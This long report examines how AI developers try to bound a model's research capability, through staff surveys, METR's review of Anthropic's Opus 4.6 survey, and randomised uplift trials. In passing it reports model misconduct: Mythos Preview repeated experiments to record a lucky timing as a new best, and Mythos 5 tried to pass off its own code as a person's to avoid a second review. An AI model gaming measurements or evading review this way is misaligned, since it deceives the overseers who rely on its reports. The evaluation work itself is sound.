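The participants' comments are in some ways more useful than the count, because they describe particular faults that an evaluator can check for in the next model. Several participants thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, since it sometimes finished a week's worth of entry-level work in less than a day with some human help. But they found that it lacked taste, missed the consequences of changes that the tests didn't cover, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic found support for these criticisms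 in records of Claude Code use inside the company, where Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

The estimates of uplift ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If all 16 people gave an estimate, the mean without the highest one is about 115%.

Anthropic did not set a rule in advance for which results would show that a model was below the threshold. It said it would broadly expect a model at the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" from most or all parts of the company, which leaves unclear whether five of 16 counts as many. Under the earlier rule, the five would not have mattered, because they were fewer than half of the participants and the median boost was below 3×. Anthropic contacted them anyway, so it evidently took their answers more seriously than the earlier rule required.

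### METR's review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used the survey to support the broader claim that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. Its main reason was that the model couldn't easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. METR (2026) published a review of this argument on May 8. Starting March 6, Anthropic had given a small METR team unpublished material, including the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR published it without redactions.

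One of the objections that METR rated as significant, rather than minor, was about the answer options. The lowest probability that participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who put the chance at 1% and a person who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but that answer is consistent with any probability below 50%.

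METR also doubted that employees are well calibrated on such questions, partly because its own randomised trial had shown that developers misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The survey on Opus 4.6 asked for an even harder judgement, because participants had to predict how far other people could improve the model in three months, even if they had barely used it themselves. Anthropic had said that participants in the earlier surveys spent more than two hours testing the model, but it gave no such figure for Opus 4.6.

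METR considered the survey's framing a minor issue. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL 4 stands for AI Safety Level 4, the level of Anthropic's safeguards at stake. A bold statement at the top described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level, which is balanced wording on its own. But the table containing the key question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so participants learned what Anthropic expected before they answered. METR thought this might lead them to understate what the model could do.

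Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could correct mistakes in one direction only, and the number of yes answers could only fall. If two people on each side had misunderstood the question, following up with everyone would have left that number unchanged. METR added that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than when filling in a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, although it saw only summaries of what they said. It classed this problem as minor too, along with the small sample.

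In its original review, METR considered the missing answer a significant issue because Anthropic had presented it as a no. METR also noticed that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but the risk report left out that word, so the result seems to cover larger improvements than the participants considered.

METR raised two further objections that would apply even to a perfect survey. First, a model might dramatically speed up AI research while people still chose the direction of that research. Second, METR wanted an explicit argument for using AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right about this, but the company had offered no evidence, such as a comparison of models with experts in each field.

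METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Based on the original risk report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had also sent it an analysis of internal use, results from a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this additional evidence meaningful but still insufficient. The evidence that convinced METR came from outside Anthropic. METR had run its own tests, and people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research.

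Evidence from months of public use reasonably supports a conclusion reached in May, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model, and never gets it for a model kept for internal use. A survey that is adequate only when combined with this evidence is therefore inadequate before release, when the developer needs it most.

### What sixteen answers can show

Even without any of these faults, 16 answers would leave a good deal of room for disagreement among the rest of the staff. Suppose that Anthropic had picked 16 people at random from a large group of similar employees, and that every one of them had firmly said no. The calculation that gave 14% for 20 failed attempts then gives this 95% upper limit on the share of the group who would say yes:

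p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

So up to about 17% of similar staff might still have disagreed. The real answers give higher limits:

| Result | 95% upper limit on the share who would say yes |
|---|---|
| 0 of 16 (as Anthropic reported it) | 17% |
| 0 of 15 (leaving out the missing answer) | 18% |
| 1 of 16 (counting the missing answer as a yes) | 26% |
| 5 of 16 (the first answers) | 55% |

Excluding the missing answer barely changes the limit, but the follow-up changes it a lot. The first answers are compatible with a small majority of similar staff expecting that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

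These limits describe employees' opinions, not the model's ability. Suppose the model had a 40% chance of being a replacement, and all 16 participants had privately given that estimate. Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16. Asking a thousand people the same question would reduce the uncertainty about what employees think, but it would not correct a mistake they all share.

The calculation also treats the answers as independent, although colleagues discuss new models with each other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom thezvi quotes, didn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. By a standard formula, n answers with an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 16 answers count as about four, and the upper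 limit rises from 17% to about 53%. Nobody knows the real correlation, so 0.2 is just an illustration.

### Which way the answers err

The survey's heading, its one-sided follow-up and the company's interest in the result all tend to make a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error for an upper bound. A developer that rules the threshold out avoids extra safeguards and analysis. Employees read at the top of the form that their answers feed into this decision, and they may not want to complicate a launch. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic understated a model's abilities for this reason, but an anonymous form with neutral wording would make that less likely.

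Employees who use the model narrowly can also underestimate it. Someone who mostly asks it to fix small bugs has never seen it attempt a week-long project, and an engineer without the best scaffold can't easily guess what the model would do with it. When Opus 4.6 optimised a kernel, changing the scaffold more than doubled its best speedup, which most employees could not have predicted from everyday use.

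Enthusiasm for the product can instead lead staff to overstate what it can do. In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, several claimed it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic conceded that it had checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

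Heavy users may also overestimate the model's general usefulness if their own work suits it, and they may credit it for what the software around it (the scaffold) contributes. Anthropic reported that four of the seven researchers surveyed about Sonnet 4.5 attributed most of their productivity boost to Claude Code rather than to improvements in the model since Opus 4.1. Confusing the two does little harm when setting an upper bound, because the bound concerns how much the model and scaffold can do together.

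If enthusiastic heavy users tend to overrate the model, a no from one of them is more convincing than a no from somebody who rarely uses it. On this reasoning, the sample for Opus 4.5 was better suited to setting an upper bound than the broader one for Opus 4.6, even though the broader sample probably better reflected the average boost across the company. The two parts of the Opus 4.6 survey may also have erred in opposite directions, because people tend to overestimate how much faster AI makes them, while the framing and the follow-up mainly affected the question about replacement.

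### Proposed remedies

METR recommended four changes to the survey itself:

- Offer an answer close to "very low", such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let participants enter any percentage.
- Ask more people.
- Report what access the participants had to the model, and for how long.
- Use neutral wording, without presenting the survey as a way to rule something out or mentioning capabilities that the company doesn't expect.

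Letting people enter a percentage would probably help most. Anthropic's form would have recorded 0 of 16 whether the 16 answers averaged 2%, with a high of 5%, or averaged 35%. Only the first result would support a claim of very low risk, as far as opinions can support one.

A large company can easily survey more people, but this solves less of the problem. To lower the upper limit on dissent from 17% to 5%, Anthropic would need 59 people, all of whom said no. If all 59 had read the same heading and barely used the model, their answers would share the same faults.

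METR also suggested evidence that doesn't depend on employees' impressions and might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of the company's algorithms over time and its spending on inputs to AI research.

When METR updated its review, it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report by stating that a participant had never directly answered the key question and by adding the word "modest". These corrections would make the report more accurate about what the survey had found, without making the survey better evidence.

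### The survey loses its place

In the next survey, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one of 18 people thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffold. This time Anthropic did not contact them, though it suspected the numbers would fall if it did. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections on March 25, but the company did not say whether this had influenced its decision.

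Publishing the first answers is better than publishing only the revised ones. The remark that they would probably fall is harder to justify, because it encourages readers to discount the answers without new evidence. Five of the 18 answers were positive, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 50%. A 50% chance is exactly the borderline in the question Anthropic had asked about Opus 4.6, so the four might have answered that question either way.

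By then Anthropic had also replaced the entry-level threshold with the one about its whole research staff and the pace of progress. A firm no to the old question would still have been useful, because a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't replace the whole research staff. But the survey results no longer supported a firm no, and the survey had never been designed to measure acceleration.

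Anthropic's staff also estimated how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity compared with having no AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was about 4×. The rule that Anthropic used until Opus 4.5 required a median below 3×, so these estimates would probably have broken it unless their median was well below the geometric mean.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what the figure means. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if each of its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour. The essay's author would expect powerful AI much sooner if that were true. Anthropic took the estimate seriously but argued that faster work on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas on a large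 scale. It put the overall acceleration below 2× and estimated that reaching 2× would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress grows as a constant power of uplift, this implies that 4× uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast:

ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

The estimate leaves a wide margin, but it depends on an uncertain relationship between researchers' output and progress, and on a self-reported figure that people may interpret differently.

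Anthropic gave a different main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview had not reached the new threshold. Its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and watching research progress. Of the judgement, the company admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model did very well on any task defined well enough to test formally.

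Anthropic described several failures to give outsiders some idea of the basis. In one, the model had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an unusually fast result as a new best, although it had noted a slower time as the stable median. In another, a user asked whether Anthropic's interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident and contradictory explanations before the user asked it to run a test, which proved it wrong.

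These examples are more informative than a checkbox answer because readers can judge how serious the failures are. They are limited as an upper bound, since a model that sometimes fails this way may not always do so. Anthropic chose the examples for being representative and easy to share, and reported that several employees had been working on such problems for months. That effort makes it less likely that a better prompt would solve the problems, but it doesn't show whether the next model will still have them.

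Later in 2026, Anthropic reported on several models without needing a new upper bound for each. Anthropic (2026) judged in May that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview. In June, it reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 after comparing it with Anthropic's larger models, and in July it judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If a stronger model is below the threshold, a weaker one should be too, unless it is unusually good at the specific work the threshold covers.

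Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did advance the frontier, and Anthropic's system cards for them have no section on a staff survey. For Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic listed examples of the model's shortcomings and of its use inside the company, measures of acceleration, and tests by METR. In one example of a shortcoming, the model tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. In September, Anthropic again relied on shortcomings, acceleration measures and outside testing to conclude that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers. Employees' impressions still matter, because someone has to notice a failure and decide that it is typical, but Anthropic no longer reports them as a count.

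It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google asks its staff a comparable question about replacement. Both have calculated time horizons from their employees' use of models, which measure how often the models complete real requests rather than what employees think of them. A survey of uplift would fit OpenAI's High threshold, which is based on uplift, better than it would fit Anthropic's replacement threshold, but it would rely on researchers' own estimates of how much the model helped them.

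## Randomised trials of AI assistance

Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but nobody measured how long the same work would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate this with a randomised trial, in which they decide at random whether a person may use AI for each task. With enough tasks, other differences between the tasks done with and without AI even out, so comparing the completion times measures the uplift from AI.

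A trial can test OpenAI's High threshold fairly directly, because that threshold is about uplift. It can put an upper bound on autonomous capability only indirectly. If a model could do a job alone, a person using it would only have to describe the task and check the result, so they should finish far faster than someone working without it. A small gain in speed is evidence that the model can't do the job alone.

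Simple arithmetic shows how much this inference depends on checking. Let f be the share of the work that the model could do alone, measured in the hours it would take by hand. Let k be the time a person needs to instruct the model and check its output, as a fraction of the time the task would take by hand. If people hand over everything the model can do, and AI makes no difference to the rest, the ratio R of working time with AI to working time without it is:

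R = (1 − f) + f × k

f = (1 − R) / (1 − k)

Suppose AI cuts working time by 20%, so R is 0.8. If instructing the model and checking its work take 10% of the time the delegated tasks would take by hand, the model could do about 22% of the job alone. If they take 50%, it could do 40%, and if they take 80%, it could do the whole job. People may also fail to hand over tasks that the model could have done, which makes f look smaller than it is and could make the upper bound too low.

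### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on large, mature open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

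When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or submitted changes, both of which can rise without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define the tasks before randomisation.

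The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate corrects for the AI-allowed tasks happening to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Without the correction, the ratio of average times gives a 34% slowdown.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite. This is what the forecasts and the result would mean for a task that takes two hours by hand:

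| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 1 h 13 min |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1 h 14 min |
| Developers' forecast before starting | −24% | 1 h 31 min |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 1 h 36 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 2 h 23 min |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting how long their work would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, and dozens of hours of using the tools barely changed their minds. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be easy to mistake for working faster.

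The slowdown is less certain than the absence of a large speedup. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes 33 recommendations for trials like this one, including a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. At that level, the interval for METR's trial would widen to between roughly 5% faster and 49% slower. By that standard, METR did not establish that AI slowed the developers down, but it did rule out a time saving of much more than 5%. The limit on time savings is what matters for an upper bound, although it applies only to these developers, projects and tools.

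### Why a capable model might save little time

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the models lacked background knowledge that the developers had never written down. The trial was too small to test these explanations separately.

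The developers may also have used the tools badly. Although 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. They also had the models generate relatively few tokens, so better elicitation might have helped. A trial measures what its participants can get out of a model, which may be well below what the model can do.

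Time spent checking the AI's output explains part of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Without this time, tasks with AI would still have taken about 4% longer than tasks without it (1.19 × 0.87 ≈ 1.04).

Checking can matter more in a company, where one person's faster coding creates work for someone else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. AI agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise by as much, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but it shows how an organisation could gain little from a model that had become much better at writing code.

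AI can save less time for people who already know a task well. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Newcomers to a project can take many times as long as its maintainers, so a model could match a newcomer and still be of little use to a maintainer.

Becker and colleagues report that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers had used, could often write the core of a requested change alone, but METR's manual reviews showed that they rarely finished the whole change to the projects' standards. Inferring the agents' abilities from uplift was therefore about right for finished work, but would have badly underestimated how much of the programming they could do.

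Results from other trials are more favourable to AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a Microsoft study of its own staff, summarises earlier controlled experiments, most of which found that people finished faster with AI. A few found no significant difference, or that people spent a lot of time checking the AI's output. Some of the largest gains came from artificial tasks. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles many examples in the models' training data.

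These results are hard to combine into one estimate. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five. They concluded that AI can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple conclusion for every setting.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

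METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

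METR considered the data an unreliable guide to AI's real effect, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without it. Taken at face value, the results for the new developers would give a reassuringly low upper bound. Even the favourable end of the interval is only a 15% saving. If instructing the AI and checking its work take 10% of the time the same work would take without AI, a 15% saving would mean that AI could do about 17% of the work alone.

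More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI, though METR thought their higher expectations of AI mattered more.

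Random assignment can't correct for this, because the coin flip comes after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two:

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 32 | 30.4 | 5% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 8 | 0.8 | 90% |
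| All ten | 40 | 31.2 | 22% |

If the developer holds back the two tasks that suit AI, the measured saving is 5% instead of 22%. The gap would be even larger if the analysis averaged the logarithms of the times, as in the 2025 trial. The saving across all ten tasks would then be about 39%. Leaving out the developers who benefit most also lowers the measured saving.

This bias is a particular problem for an upper bound on autonomy, because a task that goes from four hours to 24 minutes may be one that the model did almost entirely alone. Omitting such tasks removes the best evidence of what the model can do without help. METR thought that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias, but in this example omitting a fifth of the tasks leaves out more than three-quarters of the saving.

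Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time didn't always produce equally good work.

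Running several agents at once made the recorded times unreliable. A developer might start an agent on one task, work on another while waiting, and finish both after two hours. If the developer records two hours for each, the trial counts four hours of work when only two have passed. Some developers told METR that this made it hard to report their time.

METR believed developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it based this largely on conversations with them. It said the trial was only very weak evidence of how much had changed, and that the trial's estimate was probably a lower bound on the true gain. In its progress report for the same period, METR called the method "now unreliable".

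### How much the averages could hide

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used data that METR released to look for differences between tasks and between developers. Across the whole sample, AI reduced the time taken by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The estimated reduction was 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most.

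TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable part of the sample. This raised the estimated time saving to about 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. TFD presented the adjustment as a way to explore how large the bias might be, and stressed that no calculation can fully correct for tasks that nobody observed.

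The answer depends almost entirely on which tasks are in the missing half. If they were all like the one that took two hours instead of 20, the saving over both halves would be about 48%, or nearly twice the speed. This is an extreme assumption, but the trial's data don't rule it out. The reanalysis is therefore some evidence that the observed developers did not differ enormously, but it can't put an upper limit on uplift for the people who left.

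### Trials that don't ask people to give up AI

METR proposed several ways to fix the method. People might follow the rules if trials were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but developers would be more tempted to refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR also planned more automated task suites, questionnaires and studies of work records, none of which requires a group that works without AI.

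A trial can also give everyone the same task, so that nobody can choose only tasks that suit the rules. This makes the trial less realistic, because participants no longer work on projects they know or decide what is worth doing. It also does not measure how AI changes which tasks people choose. METR (2026) argues that the gain in the value of someone's work should lie between the speedup on their old tasks and the speedup on their new ones.

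METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, November 30, 2026) reports a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

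Everyone in the pilot could use AI, so people had no reason to refuse. METR also counted only active human time, which avoids much of the confusion about hours spent waiting for agents. But the pilot measures the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, not the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as without AI. If Opus 4.6 had made no difference, the figure would be 1.8.

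The task also has a numerical score to improve, which makes it the kind of work that current models do best. The result probably overstates the gain across AI research as a whole, so it would be a fairly cautious upper bound on that gain. Because the task is fixed, evaluators can also give it to the model alone and see directly how much the human adds, which they could not do in the earlier trials.

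*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, suggests doing without a control group. Evaluators would estimate how long each task would take a person without AI, then time people doing it with the latest model. One example task is writing a basic interpreter to run JavaScript code, which the post estimates would take 80 hours without AI. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as AI research.

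This would be cheap enough to repeat for every release, but the result would depend largely on the estimates of unaided time. METR's researchers can usually guess the lengths of its tasks only to within a factor of four. If the same held for the interpreter, the unaided time could be anywhere from 20 to 320 hours, and someone who finished in one hour with AI would have an uplift of 20 to 320 times. Comparisons between models would be more reliable, because they would all use the same estimate.

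All of these designs depend on people following the rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed and monitoring whether people use AI when they shouldn't. In METR's 2025 trial, developers did not use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and METR found that they did use it in 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden. AI use therefore differed between the two groups of tasks by about 78 percentage points instead of 100. In a trial of a helpful model, the same pattern would reduce the measured benefit by about a fifth.

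### Pretending to have a much better model

METR has also tried to estimate the uplift from models that don't exist yet. Kwa (2026) describes a two-hour exercise in which three METR staff, a manager and two researchers, pretended to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours, when the best real models had a horizon of about 12 hours. The participants kept their actual priorities and simulated two days of work, writing down what they and their agents did each hour. Kwa acted as gamemaster and decided how well the agents performed on tasks that were hard to check.

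Most participants estimated that they got three to five times as much done as they would have with real AI from February 2026. A time horizon about 17 times as long had thus given an estimated speedup of 3 at the low end, which suggests this relationship:

speedup ∝ horizon^0.39

Kwa warned against putting much weight on the number, since the players may have overestimated how much they would finish. But if uplift grows this slowly, measuring it is an insensitive way to detect changes in autonomous capability. By this formula, the 1.8-fold speedup in METR's November pilot would correspond to a time horizon about 4.5 times as long, or about 2.8 times as long using the high end of the players' estimates.

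The exercise also suggested why the gain was so much smaller than the increase in horizon. The agents could carry out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time deciding what they wanted, understanding results and giving feedback. Kwa sketched a future research project that would last 42 days but include only about 8 hours of work by agents, not counting the time to run experiments, so infinitely fast agents would shorten it by less than 1%. Most of the remaining time would go to experiments, outside data collection and reviews.

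Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could ease some of these bottlenecks by predicting what reviewers would say or how an experiment would turn out. People could then revise their work before asking for real feedback. If this worked, uplift could rise sharply even if models couldn't do longer tasks. The exercise can't show whether he is right, because the players had to imagine both the agents' work and its quality, but it gives a reason not to treat a three- or fourfold gain as proof that models are far from working alone.

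### How long a trial takes

Even a well-designed trial usually finishes too late to inform the release of the model it tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants worked over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026, about half a year later. By METR's latest estimate of the trend, the time horizon of the best models roughly triples in half a year.

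METR (2026) published an account by Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The project took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million, although Righetti thought a shortage of skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. Companies, by contrast, typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release.

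METR's trials of developers had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Becker and colleagues published their results in July 2025, only a month after the study period ended, but the results covered only tools from the first half of that year. The follow-up started in August, and METR reported on it in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The November pilot was much simpler, but Anthropic was already comparing another model with Fable 5 in July.

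Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Developers would rely on the benchmarks between trials. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so testing several models together adds relatively little. A company that learned from a trial that it had underestimated a model could then tighten its safeguards. This works only if the company can still change how people use the model and the risk before the results arrive is tolerable. A developer that has already published a model's weights can't take them back.

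## Self-reported and observed productivity gains

Developers that can't wait for a trial can ask people how much AI helps them, or examine records of what they produced. Both methods are easy enough to repeat for every new model. But neither compares randomised groups, so someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. That estimate depends heavily on which work it covers.

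### Why speed and value differ

METR defines three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they do now would take without it. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth once they have rearranged their time to make use of AI. Under some simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

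Suppose an engineer codes for half of an eight-hour day and spends the other half on planning and meetings. AI makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, and the engineer still codes for four hours a day:

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old day's work | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 | 1.8 |
| The new day's work | 40 + 4 = 44 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 5.5 |

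The engineer can do the tasks that used to fill a day 1.8 times faster, but the work the engineer now finishes in a day would previously have taken five and a half days.

The gain in value should be at least 1.8, because the engineer could use the spare time for more of the old mix of work, and would change the mix only to produce more value. It should be at most 5.5, because an engineer without AI would not spend 40 of 44 hours on code when a more balanced mix would produce the same value in less time. In METR's example, value is the square root of the amount of code times the amount of other work. By that formula, ten times as much code makes the engineer's work about 3.2 times as valuable (√10).

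The range widens as AI improves. If coding were only twice as fast, the range would run from 1.33 to 1.5. If coding took almost no time, uplift on old tasks would approach 2 and uplift on new tasks would grow without bound.

The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. They may also use AI on a task because they enjoy it or want to learn.

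METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes work that employees would not otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The company would probably never have paid for four years of this work, so the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in time.

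An upper bound on autonomy, though, doesn't depend on whether the work was worth doing. A model that completes a four-year cleanup with little help has shown what it can do, even if nobody needed the cleanup. Uplift in value better indicates whether AI is speeding up research, but it can miss abilities that people currently use on unimportant work.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR recruited them through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and paid about 70% of them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have thought about AI more than most or hold unusual views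 about it.

The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times:

- how many months it would have taken to produce last month's value without AI
- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

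Somebody who would have produced half the value without AI should also say that the same value would have taken about two months. METR was surprised that the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. It had also expected people to name a larger number of copies than months, since several people have to coordinate their work, but the data did not clearly show this. Redwood Research also distinguishes between making every employee faster and hiring more employees, and considers a given multiple of speed much more useful than the same multiple of headcount. If respondents gave similar answers about copies and months, many of them may have been reporting a general impression of AI's usefulness instead of making two separate estimates.

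METR had several reasons to think the answers were too high. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the earlier trial, though they might have overcorrected or have work that suits AI less. METR also read the seven responses that gave a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of these people and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that didn't fit METR's impression of what agents can do. One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of the person's output more than its value.

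The earlier trial gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. The developers in it believed that AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was about 0.84 times what it would have been without AI. If the people in the survey overestimated by the same proportion, the true gains in value would be between about 0.9 and 1.3 times. This probably corrects too much, since by 2026 the tools had improved and people had more practice with them, but a self-reported gain of 1.4 times is still compatible with no gain.

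METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and define it carefully. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may judge more accurately than employees describing their own work.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was among its most capable models. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work and said it made them 50% more productive. They recalled these figures being 28% and 20% a year earlier.

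The sample was less selective than METR's, but it wasn't random. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal channels and another 64 from the 207 people it messaged directly (31%). The first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the employee's name, and this lack of anonymity may have encouraged people to praise the company's product.

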